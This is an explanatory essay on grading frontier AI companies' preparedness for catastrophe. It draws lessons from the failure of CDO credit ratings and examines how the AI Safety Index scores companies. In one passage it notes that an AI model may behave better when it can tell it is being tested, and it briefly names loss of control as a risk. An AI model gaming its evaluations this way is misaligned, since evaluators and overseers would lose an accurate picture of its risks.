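# Rating AI companies' preparedness for catastrophes that have no loss history

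## How ratings work and why a loss history matters

A preparedness grade for an AI company is an outsider's judgement of how well it could prevent, detect and limit a catastrophe that its models might cause. Several organisations now publish such grades for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. No AI model has yet caused such a catastrophe, so nobody can check the grades by counting how often well-graded and badly graded companies went on to fail. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, faced a similar problem in the early 2000s. They had to rate collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), a new kind of security with no loss history. A loss history is a record of past failures large enough to show how often they happen and what they cost. Many of the CDOs that the agencies graded highest failed in 2007 and 2008.

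### Bonds, defaults and ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower, or issuer, promises to pay interest on fixed dates and to return the original sum at the end. An issuer that breaks the promise defaults. Investors seldom lose everything in a default. Holders of ordinary unsecured bonds issued by US companies have historically got back 40 to 50 per cent of their money.

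A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower won't repay a debt. John Moody published the first ratings for the public in 1909, mostly of railroad bonds, and sold them to investors in manuals, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*. Since the early 1970s, issuers have paid for the ratings instead. The best-known scale runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and down, with pluses and minuses between. Bonds rated BBB- or above are "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative". This line gained legal force in 1936, when a US banking regulator barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative.

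Given enough time, anyone can check corporate ratings against actual defaults. An analyst takes every company that held a rating on 1 January of a given year, groups the companies by grade, and counts how many in each group default over the next one, five or ten years. The analyst then does the same for each of the other starting years and averages the results. S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) does this for 1981 to 2024, a period with 3,556 defaults.

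| Rating | Companies on 1 January 2024 | Defaults during 2024 | Average share defaulting within ten years, 1981–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 7 | 0 | 0.67% |
| AA | 285 | 0 | 0.65% |
| A | 1,399 | 0 | 1.03% |
| BBB | 1,848 | 1 | 2.86% |
| BB | 1,190 | 2 | 10.44% |
| B | 1,744 | 30 | 22.02% |
| CCC/C | 342 | 97 | 50.43% |

Default rates rise with each step down the rating scale, except from AAA to AA. Few companies hold these top two grades and defaults among them are rare, and S&P Global attributes such anomalies to small samples. Even more than forty years of data are barely enough to distinguish the two grades.

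The length of the record matters as much as its size. The default rate for B-rated companies was 0.25 per cent in 2007, the lowest in the series, and 10.87 per cent in 2009. An analyst with data from only the good years would have thought these companies far safer than they were.

Estimating default rates for the highest grades takes a lot of data. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) reports that the default rates the agency Fitch took from historical data were 0.02 per cent a year for AAA bonds and 0.75 per cent for BBB-, with eight grades in between. At 0.02 per cent, an agency would have to watch 5,000 companies for a year to expect one default. Corporate raters could distinguish between such small risks because they had records of thousands of companies over many decades.

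### A CDO in miniature

A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds split into tranches, which are sold to investors and take losses in a fixed order. Coval and colleagues explain the mechanism with a pool of three $1 bonds, each with a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The CDO's creator sells three $1 tranches against the pool. The junior tranche loses its dollar if any bond defaults, the middle tranche if at least two default, and the senior tranche only if all three do.

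If the bonds fail independently of one another, the junior tranche has a 27.1 per cent chance of default, the middle tranche 2.8 per cent and the senior tranche 0.1 per cent. Two-thirds of the money is now in claims that are safer than any bond in the pool, although the bonds themselves are as risky as before. The expected losses on the three tranches add up to 30 cents, the same as on the three bonds, but the CDO has moved most of the loss to investors in the junior tranche.

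The senior investor's protection depends on how independently the bonds default. If all three always default together, each tranche has the same 10 per cent chance of default as the bonds, and the senior investor has gained no protection. The tendency of borrowers to default together is called default correlation. Raters could ignore it when rating single companies, but not when rating CDOs.

The safe share grows as more bonds are added to the pool. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds rated BB+, just below investment grade. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of default within five years and returned half its value after a default. They assumed a modest default correlation of 0.20. The junior tranche took the first 6 per cent of losses, a "mezzanine" tranche took the next 6 per cent, and the senior tranche took the rest. Because of this 12 per cent cushion, called the senior tranche's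 subordination, 24 bonds had to default before senior investors lost anything, while the expected number of defaults was five. The senior tranche made up 88 per cent of the pool, and its simulated chance of a loss was low enough to match the record of AAA corporate bonds, even though the underlying bonds were speculative.

The CDOs at the centre of the financial crisis added another round of pooling. Banks had already pooled mortgages, many of them subprime (loans to borrowers with weak credit), and sold tranches of those pools. The BBB tranches were hard to sell, so bankers built CDOs to buy them, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. The rating agencies accepted that if one BBB tranche went bad, the next had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time. On that assumption, bankers could turn a pool of BBB tranches mostly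 into AAA ones, as in the simulation.

But a BBB mortgage tranche is a thin slice, so it tends to either survive intact or be wiped out. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) calculate in *Collateral Damage*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, that losses of about 8 per cent on the underlying mortgages were enough to wipe out the average BBB tranche. In early 2007 the consensus forecast of those losses was already 3 to 5 per cent. A housing downturn that caused losses twice the forecast could therefore destroy most of what the CDOs owned.

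### Old letters on a new security

Nobody could test the CDO ratings the way S&P tests its corporate ratings. Cordell and colleagues identified 727 publicly traded CDOs of this type, which raised $641 billion between 1999 and 2007. Almost two-thirds were issued in 2006 and 2007, too late to build a track record before the crash. The older CDOs were a poor guide to the newer ones because they held different assets. In 1999 and 2000, mortgage-related securities made up only 21 per cent of the total, alongside assets such as aircraft leases and loans on mobile homes. By 2006, the CDOs consisted overwhelmingly of subprime mortgage securities and pieces of other CDOs.

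The little experience that existed was misleading. Several early mixed pools did badly in the recession of 2000–2001, and the industry concluded that their managers had invested in too many sectors they did not understand. It responded by concentrating on residential mortgages, which had performed well, and this made the next generation of CDOs far more likely to fail all at once.

CDOs had no loss record of their own, so rating agencies relied on the record of corporate bonds. Fender and Kiff (2004) describe the procedure in *CDO rating methodology*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper published three years before the crisis. An agency estimated the losses on the pool with a model, worked out who would bear them, and converted the result into a letter rating benchmarked to the past performance of corporate bonds. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*,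 MacKenzie (2011) found from interviews and documents that all three large agencies also took their existing ratings of the mortgage securities as given. They passed the pool to their CDO analysts, who treated it largely as another variant of CDO.

Issuers had good reason to want the familiar letter ratings, because a pension fund or insurer could then buy a CDO without understanding it, by comparing its interest rate with that on any other AAA security. Coval and colleagues call this effect "an illusion of comparability". Many investors also had little choice about following ratings. MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74 per cent of US fund managers worked under a minimum-rating rule. About 60 per cent of structured products (CDOs and similar securities) held a AAA rating, against less than 1 per cent of corporate bonds, a difference that might have raised doubts.

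The ratings then collapsed. In 2007 alone Moody's downgraded 14 per cent of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, which include mortgage securities. Cordell and colleagues give the best measure of the final damage, adding the losses up to March 2011 to those still expected. Senior AAA tranches lost 55 per cent of their value on average. Junior AAA tranches, the next in line, lost 80 per cent, and at least half of them lost everything. Across all tranches the losses came to $420 billion of the original $641 billion. Since 71 per cent of these losses had already happened when the study was done, the forecasts for the rest would have to be badly wrong to change the overall result. By contrast, companies rated AAA have had a less than 1 per cent chance of defaulting within ten years.

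### AI companies and their graders

The grades for AI companies mostly concern three kinds of catastrophe. The first is misuse that kills large numbers of people, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help. The second is a major cyberattack that a model plans or carries out, for example on a power grid or a payment system. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it.

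A company's main public commitment on these dangers is its safety framework, a policy that lists the model capabilities the company considers dangerous and the steps it will take when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Under a typical commitment, the company tests each new model for its ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a threshold, the company must protect it better against theft and block dangerous requests before release. The company itself usually writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has reached it.

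Evaluators, in the broad sense, are outside bodies that grade, audit or review an AI company's safety practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how they manage risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR test models and review safety measures but don't give companies an overall grade.

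### How far the comparison goes

An AI evaluator has even less loss data than the CDO raters, who could at least look up defaults on mortgages and companies. A frontier AI company is also at least as hard to analyse as a CDO. The average CDO held 137 assets, many of them slices of other pools, and the same 5,496 BBB subprime securities appeared 36,901 times across the 727 CDOs, directly or through side bets on their performance. An AI company is complex in a different way, because it combines staff, security, procedures and models whose behaviour even their developers cannot fully predict.

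In both cases the rated party knows more than the rater, but the AI evaluator is probably at a greater disadvantage. Cordell and colleagues point out that with the right database and enough skill, an analyst could trace nearly every CDO back to its mortgages. They also found that the ten CDOs with no published list of assets did significantly worse than the rest, although ten is a small number. No public database contains an AI company's internal test results, security arrangements or unreleased models, so an evaluator sees what the company chooses to show unless a law or contract requires more.

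Credit rating agencies and evaluators of AI companies also both face commercial pressure. Moody's earned 44 per cent of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products, more than from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. A good grade can help an AI company compete for customers and investors, and the company can reward a friendly evaluator with access even if it pays no fee.

The comparison with structured securities is weakest on sample size. Raters graded tens of thousands of these securities, whereas there are perhaps ten frontier AI companies. If ten companies operated for ten years without a catastrophe, the yearly risk per company could still be 3 per cent, because at that rate 100 company-years would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing safely. AI companies will not build up enough history for a table like S&P's in any practical amount of time, and the early data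 would describe models long out of use, much as data on the CDOs of 1999 described a different product from later CDOs. With so few companies, however, an evaluator can study each one in more depth than a rating agency could study each CDO.

The victims differ too. Investors in CDOs chose to buy them and received interest for the risk. Others suffered when the banking system nearly failed, but the first losses fell on these investors, who had signed a contract and had a financial reason to question the grade. The people an engineered epidemic would kill have no contract with the AI company and are offered no price they could turn down to avoid the risk. The market therefore corrects an evaluator of AI companies much less than it corrected the credit raters, and it was late to correct even them.

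Someone who wants to misuse an AI model will look for gaps in its safeguards and try again after each repair, whereas mortgage borrowers did not study the rating models to default in the most damaging way. The AI model may add to the difficulty if it behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Credit ratings had a milder form of this problem, since banks learned what the agencies required for a AAA rating and designed their CDOs to just meet it.

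Credit rating agencies also had a chance to revise their grades after the defaults of 2007 and 2008, whereas the worst AI catastrophes might leave no one able to do so. The agencies survived and now have those defaults in their data, and holders of senior AAA tranches recovered a little under half their money on average.

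## Deciding what the grade claims

Some rating agencies graded collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) on the probability of default and others on expected loss, but few investors paid attention to the difference. A grade for an AI company is even easier to misread, because it could describe how the company compares with its rivals, how well it meets a fixed standard, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Each claim needs different evidence, so the evaluator has to choose one before scoring.

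### One letter, two measurements

Moody's describes its long-term ratings as measures of expected loss, which for a single bond is the chance of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors lose if it defaults. S&P concentrates on the chance of default, though its rating of a particular bond may also reflect the bond's repayment priority in a bankruptcy and how much its holders would recover (S&P Global Ratings, 2025). For CDOs, the rating analysis had to determine the deal's long-term default risk, according to GlobalCapital's *Standard & Poor's CDO Evaluator*.

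Tranches with the same probability of default can have very different expected losses. Suppose two tranches each have a 1 per cent chance of default, meaning that they suffer any loss at all. One is thick and loses 4 per cent of its value, on average, when losses reach it. The other is thin and loses everything. The expected loss is 0.04 per cent on the thick tranche and 1 per cent on the thin one, 25 times as much. An agency that considers only the probability of default would give both the same letter grade. The BBB mortgage tranches that filled the CDOs were thin, like the second tranche.

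Investors treated Moody's Aaa and S&P's AAA as interchangeable, and assumed that both meant the same for a CDO as for a company. Krahnen and Wilde (2009), in *CDOs and Systematic Risk*, simulated losses on asset-backed securities, compared them with losses on corporate bonds within and across rating classes, and found that the risks differed significantly and systematically. One remedy is to publish the probability of default and the loss if it happens separately. Moody's at one point planned to give some speculative-grade companies a rating for each, GlobalCapital reported in *Moody's Plans New Ratings Guidelines*.

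AI evaluators must also choose whether a grade measures expected loss or the chance of a defined event. One company might have a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100 people, and another a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to one that kills 100,000. The expected loss is one death a year in both cases, although an attack is a thousand times likelier at the first company. A government that worries mainly about attacks too large for its hospitals would want to tell the two companies apart. For the worst outcomes, the expected loss depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well. The chance of a defined event, such as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people within five years, is easier to state and debate.

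An evaluator can avoid both numbers by claiming only to rank companies. In *Rating Symbols and Definitions*, Moody's calls its ratings opinions of "relative credit risks", but it also describes idealised default probabilities and expected losses as parameters for its rating models, so there are numbers behind the ranking. No AI evaluator has equivalent numbers.

### Preparedness and remaining risk

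Remaining risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens despite a company's preparedness. It also depends on how dangerous the company's models are and how many people try to misuse them, so a company's remaining risk can rise even as its preparedness improves.

Suppose the yearly chance of a dangerous attempt is 1 per cent and the company's safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts. The remaining risk is 0.10 per cent. A year later, the company has a more capable model, which raises the chance of an attempt to 4 per cent, and better safeguards, which stop 95 per cent. It deserves a better preparedness grade because it lets through half the share of attempts it did before, but the remaining risk has doubled to 0.20 per cent. To keep the risk at 0.10 per cent, the safeguards would need to stop 97.5 per cent of attempts.

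A company's score can stay level while its remaining risk rises, and this may have happened at Anthropic in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic's overall score in the index was 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026. If its preparedness stayed level while its models became much better at hacking, its remaining risk probably rose. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which makes the size of any increase hard to judge.

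A badly prepared company can also pose less risk than a well-prepared one if its models can do less. The Institute kept DeepSeek in the index although the Chinese company had none of the ten most capable models when the Institute chose whom to grade. DeepSeek's failing grade does not mean it is more dangerous than the leader. Anthropic, which came first, could be both the best prepared of the nine companies and among the most dangerous. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking in November 2026, four months after it came first in the index. The report is a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement.

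Some people want a claim about how much risk remains. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the index's reviewers, asks companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is below one in a hundred million, as Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Russell adds that companies admit the risk could be as high as one in three and cannot justify their figures. Readers can't tell from a grade in the index where a company stands between those numbers.

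An evaluator without a loss history should grade preparedness, because a company's policies, tests, staff and security arrangements already exist and can be inspected. The evaluator should also state separately, alongside the grade, how dangerous the company's models have become. Otherwise, readers will assume that a better grade means the risk has fallen.

### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

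The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known attempt to grade these companies, and its Summer 2026 edition is the fourth. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders check them.
- Current Harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, known incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks covers the companies' published policies on dangerous capabilities.
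- Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing covers openness about models, incidents and lobbying.

The Institute's staff collected evidence on each indicator up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. They also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Reviewers then received the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in every domain assigned to them. A short scale describes each letter. In Existential Safety, for example, a B means a strong strategy with technical methods likely to prevent catastrophe, and a D means vague or incomplete plans with little technical rigour. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within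 a domain.

The index therefore claims to measure companies against fixed standards, but readers often treat it as a ranking. *TIME* covered the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), under the headline "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?" The Institute encourages this by listing the companies' places among its main findings. In Summer 2026 it reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth. Meta's score did improve, from 1.10 to 1.32, but xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below 0.9, so Meta would have come fourth even with its old score.

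The index also grades companies rather than products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models behave in use. A similarly named index, which appeared in December 2026 in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could do well on that test even if its developer had no plan for what to do if someone stole the model.

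#### Recomputing a score

The Institute uses US grade points, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's domain letters convert as follows:

| Domain | Anthropic's letter | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 |
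| Governance and Accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

The Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. The points for the six letter grades add up to 15.3, for an average of 2.55, but the published score is 2.66. The two differ because the letter grades don't show the decimals of the domain scores.

The Institute appears to round scores down to the next letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet it became a C+. All nine published scores are higher than the averages of the companies' letters, as we would expect if scores were rounded down. Rounding to the nearest letter cannot explain Z.ai's published score of 0.88, because the highest domain scores that method allows would average 0.82. Rounding down matters most at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers every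 score from 0 up to 0.7.

Small changes in score can therefore change the letter grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+. Seven months later, the Summer 2026 edition gave it 2.28, a C, with an arrow to mark the decline. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the Institute added two indicators. Any of these changes could account for the 0.03-point difference. The Summer 2026 edition is also inconsistent, giving OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in a paragraph of its results.

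The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A domain score of 2.0 could come from reviewers who all gave a C or from an even split between A and F. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so a letter grade may be based on fewer than seven opinions. The published comments show at least some disagreement. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The Institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming who gave them.

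### Averages and weakest parts

Anthropic has a C+ overall but a D+ in Existential Safety, the domain that covers its preparations to control highly capable AI. That domain counts for only a sixth of the overall score, the same as Information Sharing, so Anthropic could have received zero in it and still earned a C+ overall.

A weakest-domain rule would give each company the lowest of its six domain grades. Anthropic and OpenAI would receive a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. A softer version would cap the overall grade one step above the lowest domain grade, so a company whose lowest grade is a D+ could get at most a C-.

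| Company | Published score and grade | Average of domain letters | Weakest domain | With a one-step cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.55 | D+ | C- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.10 | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 1.95 | D | D+ |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.05 | F | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 0.57 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.68 | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 0.45 | F | F |
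| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0.23 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0.12 | F | F |

The weakest-domain rule would turn the whole index into a grade for Existential Safety, because no company did worse in any other domain. It would no longer separate Meta, which has a safety framework and tests its models, from Mistral, which has no framework and failed five domains. Meta also could not raise its overall grade by improving in other domains. The cap keeps some of these distinctions, although where to set it is a matter of judgement.

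The right rule depends on whether strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a thief must get past two defences to steal a company's model. If one stops 95 per cent of attempts and the other stops 45 per cent of the rest, 2.75 per cent get through. A weakest-part rule would be too harsh here, because it would grade the company on the weaker defence alone. Now suppose the two defences cover separate routes, and the company stops 95 per cent of attempts to trick the model into helping with an attack but only 45 per cent of attempts to steal it. A well-informed attacker will choose theft and succeed 55 per cent of the time. Averaging the two figures gives 70 per cent in both cases, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

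The index's domains are not defences of either kind. Openness about a model's instructions may help outsiders find faults, but it can't replace a plan for keeping control of the model. Someone interested only in catastrophes might average just Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. Using the published letter grades, this would shrink Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 0.45 points to 0.13 and move xAI from seventh place to fifth. Other choices are defensible, since good governance also matters in a crisis, but an evaluator has to make the choice openly because it changes the result.

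The indicators raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the ten in Information Sharing, one records whether a company answered the Institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Both are weak evidence that a company could stop a catastrophe, though they may show its attitude to risk. Spending on protecting models from theft would be much better evidence, but the Institute leaves it out because companies rarely disclose it.

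### Whether to grade at all

The case for grading is that it puts pressure on companies and makes them easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute wants to make safety practices visible so that companies' concern for their reputation offsets the commercial reward for neglecting those practices. Few customers or legislators will read the more than 80 pages of evidence behind the Summer 2026 grades, but they can compare nine companies' letter grades in a minute.

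Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and pointed out that more than half of them now answer it. This is modest evidence, because five companies also answered the previous survey; xAI has since dropped out and Meta has joined. There are signs of change on particular indicators. In December 2025 the Institute noted Anthropic's promise to publish its whistleblowing policy, and the company had done so by the next edition. Yet the scores of all three leaders fell slightly between the two editions, and four companies weakened earlier pledges to pause development. Legal deadlines were also approaching in the United States and Europe then, so it is hard to credit the index with any improvement.

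The case against letter grades is that they imply knowledge nobody has. School grades are meaningful because teachers know the right answers and have marked many pupils, and bond ratings were meaningful because agencies had seen thousands of companies repay or default. Nobody has seen which safety practices prevent an AI catastrophe. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, which is a pass in school, but its reviewers did not mean that the company had passed. One called the company's plan for the gravest risks "sensible but entirely inadequate", and the Institute considers even the strongest companies far from adequate. A reader who sees only the letter may be reassured by a grade that was meant as a warning.

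People can also use grades in ways the raters never intended, as regulators did when they wrote bond ratings into banking rules. If governments or insurers began to require a C from AI companies, the companies would have a strong reason to seek that grade, whether or not it was related to safety.

Critics also disagree with the standards. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download and modify, whose customers can add whatever safeguards they need. Responsible customers can do that, but a terrorist who downloads a model can remove safeguards just as easily. Axios also noted that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, though it might have ranked the companies similarly.

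If evaluators refused to grade, readers would rely on the companies' accounts of themselves or on journalists' rankings. Some comparisons also need no loss history. Anyone can verify that five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, and an evaluator can judge whether a framework sets measurable thresholds and names someone with the power to stop a release. But without a loss history, evaluators don't know whether a company with better plans is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

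It is better to grade only the parts that evidence can support, and to give an overall letter only if the evaluator can defend the rule that combines them. Companies that disclose little are the hardest to grade, and the Institute admits that it struggles to distinguish them from companies that do little. An F treats silence as failure. "Not rated" would be more accurate, but it would let a company avoid a bad grade by disclosing nothing. An evaluator could instead give a low grade for disclosure and mark the other domains as unknown.

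It also helps to write the claim as a sentence before choosing a letter grade. For Anthropic, it might read, "Reviewers using evidence available by 3 June 2026, much of it from the company, found a detailed safety framework with thresholds that are hard to measure, and weak plans for controlling highly capable AI." Readers can check most of this claim against published documents, and it contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

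## Choosing who pays and appoints the evaluator

Since the 1970s, bond issuers have chosen and paid the agencies that rate their bonds. In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors on similar terms. Evidence from bond ratings suggests that this arrangement tends to raise grades, especially when the product is hard to judge and a few large clients supply most of the work, both of which are true of frontier AI. A remedy worked in a field experiment with pollution auditors in India, but it needed a regulator to run it.

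### How issuers came to pay

Moody's sold ratings to subscribers for about sixty years before it began charging corporate issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White 2010) offers several possible reasons without settling on one. Photocopiers made it easy for subscribers to share ratings with people who hadn't paid. The collapse of the railroad Penn Central in 1970 frightened lenders, so issuers became more willing to pay for ratings that would reassure them. Regulations also kept banks and other institutions away from poorly rated bonds, which made a rating worth more to an issuer than to any single subscriber.

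The change gave issuers of ordinary corporate bonds only limited power over their ratings. Moody's and S&P rated almost every large US corporate bond whether or not the issuer asked, so an issuer could not easily hide an unwelcome rating. A bank arranging a CDO could do so easily, because it showed the proposed deal to several agencies, heard roughly what rating each would give, and hired the agencies whose ratings it liked. An agency that lost the job earned little or nothing for its analysis.

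### Picking the best of three honest grades

Asking several raters and using the most favourable result is called rating shopping. It inflates grades even if every rater is honest.

Suppose an AI company deserves a C, worth 2 points. Three graders assess it independently, and each is equally likely to give it a B (3 points), a C or a D (1 point), so each is right on average. The company sees all three grades and publishes the best. Of the 27 equally likely combinations, 19 contain at least one B, 7 have a C as the best grade, and one has three Ds. The average published grade is (19 × 3 + 7 × 2 + 1 × 1) ÷ 27, or 2.67, which is nearly a B-. With five graders, the average rises to 2.86.

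The inflation depends on how much the graders disagree. If they differed by only a tenth of a point either way, the best of three would average 2.07, and shopping would gain little. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this effect. In the model, raters disagree more about complex securities than simple ones, so published ratings rise as a market moves towards complex securities, even though no rater has lowered its standards. More competition among raters increases the inflation, because the issuer has more ratings to choose from.

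A reader who knew that the company had consulted three graders could subtract 0.67 from the grade, but the reader sees only one grade and doesn't know how many others exist. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds investors who take ratings at face value, and raters who weigh the fee for a generous rating against the damage to their reputation if it proves wrong. In its model, two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a single one, and ratings are most inflated in booms, when trusting investors are plentiful and failures are rare.

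Their remedies are to make issuers pay before they learn the rating and to publish every rating an agency produces. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, secured part of this in June 2008, when there were few new mortgage securities to review. The three large agencies agreed to charge for initial reviews of these securities whether or not the bank then hired them.

Data on the securities give mixed support for rating shopping, where an issuer picks the agency that offers the best rating. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if the other agencies had been less generous. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA CDO tranches with two ratings did worse than those with one, which fits better with rating catering, where an agency relaxes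 its own standard to win or keep a client.

### Does it matter who pays?

Between 1970 and 1974, issuers paid Moody's for bond ratings while investors still paid S&P. Because both agencies rated many of the same bonds, S&P's later switch to charging issuers created something close to an experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared their ratings on almost 800 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average while investors paid for them. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

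Using Moody's as a benchmark controls for anything that affected both agencies equally, such as the recession of 1973–75. It can't rule out some other change inside S&P in 1974. But the increase was concentrated among bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain by being generous. An unrelated change in method would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The comparison doesn't establish that S&P's ratings became less accurate, because they may have been too harsh before.

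In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the accuracy of Moody's and S&P ratings as Fitch, a much smaller rival, grew. Fitch's share of corporate ratings rose from about a tenth in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later. It rose faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare Moody's and S&P ratings where Fitch was strong with those where it was weak. As Fitch's share rose, its rivals' ratings went up, tracked bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting defaults.

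Bae, Kang and Wang dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They argue that Fitch happened to gain market share in industries that differed in other ways, and they find no link between its share and inflated ratings after accounting for those differences. The evidence that payment by issuers raises ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that competition does.

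Researchers have also studied the effect of payment by looking at the few agencies that sell to investors, mostly Egan-Jones, a small American agency. *Differential Properties in the Ratings of Certified versus Non-Certified Bond-Rating Agencies* (Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman, 2006) found that Egan-Jones changed its ratings earlier than Moody's. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, another subscriber-paid firm, and found that Moody's was slower to downgrade companies heading for default. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones started covering the same company. Xia's result may be the most useful for AI, since it suggests that a small independent grader can improve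 the work of graders whom the companies pay.

The agencies in these comparisons differ in more than who pays them. Until late 2007, US regulators did not recognise Egan-Jones's ratings, so a downgrade by Moody's could force investors to sell, but one by Egan-Jones did not. Beaver and colleagues attribute much of the difference in timing to this official role. Moody's ratings were also slower but more stable, and investors dislike having to trade on a change that the agency soon reverses.

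Investors also have reasons to want a wrong rating. A fund that holds a bond and must sell it if it loses its investment grade would rather the agency didn't downgrade it. *Conflicts of Interest in Subscriber-Paid Credit Ratings* (Bonsall, Gillette and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that such pressures affect Egan-Jones too. Despite relying on subscribers, the firm also accepted an 18-month bar in 2013 on giving officially recognised ratings to asset-backed and government securities, to settle charges that it had overstated its experience with them.

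### Why issuer-pays survived

Only subscribers can see ratings that investors pay for, whereas an agency paid by issuers can publish its ratings to everyone, including small investors and journalists. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that payment by investors would reduce the bias in their model, but warn that too few investors might pay and the ratings might disappear. This problem would be worse for AI, because hardly anyone would buy a subscription to find out how well a company could prevent an engineered epidemic, even though almost everyone would benefit from knowing.

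Defenders also argue that a rater's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. Covitz and Harrison (2003) tested this in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*. If agencies delayed bad news to please their most valuable clients, the prices of those clients' bonds should have fallen unusually long before the downgrades. Covitz and Harrison found no such pattern and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Most of the good record of corporate ratings also dates from after the switch to issuer-pays.

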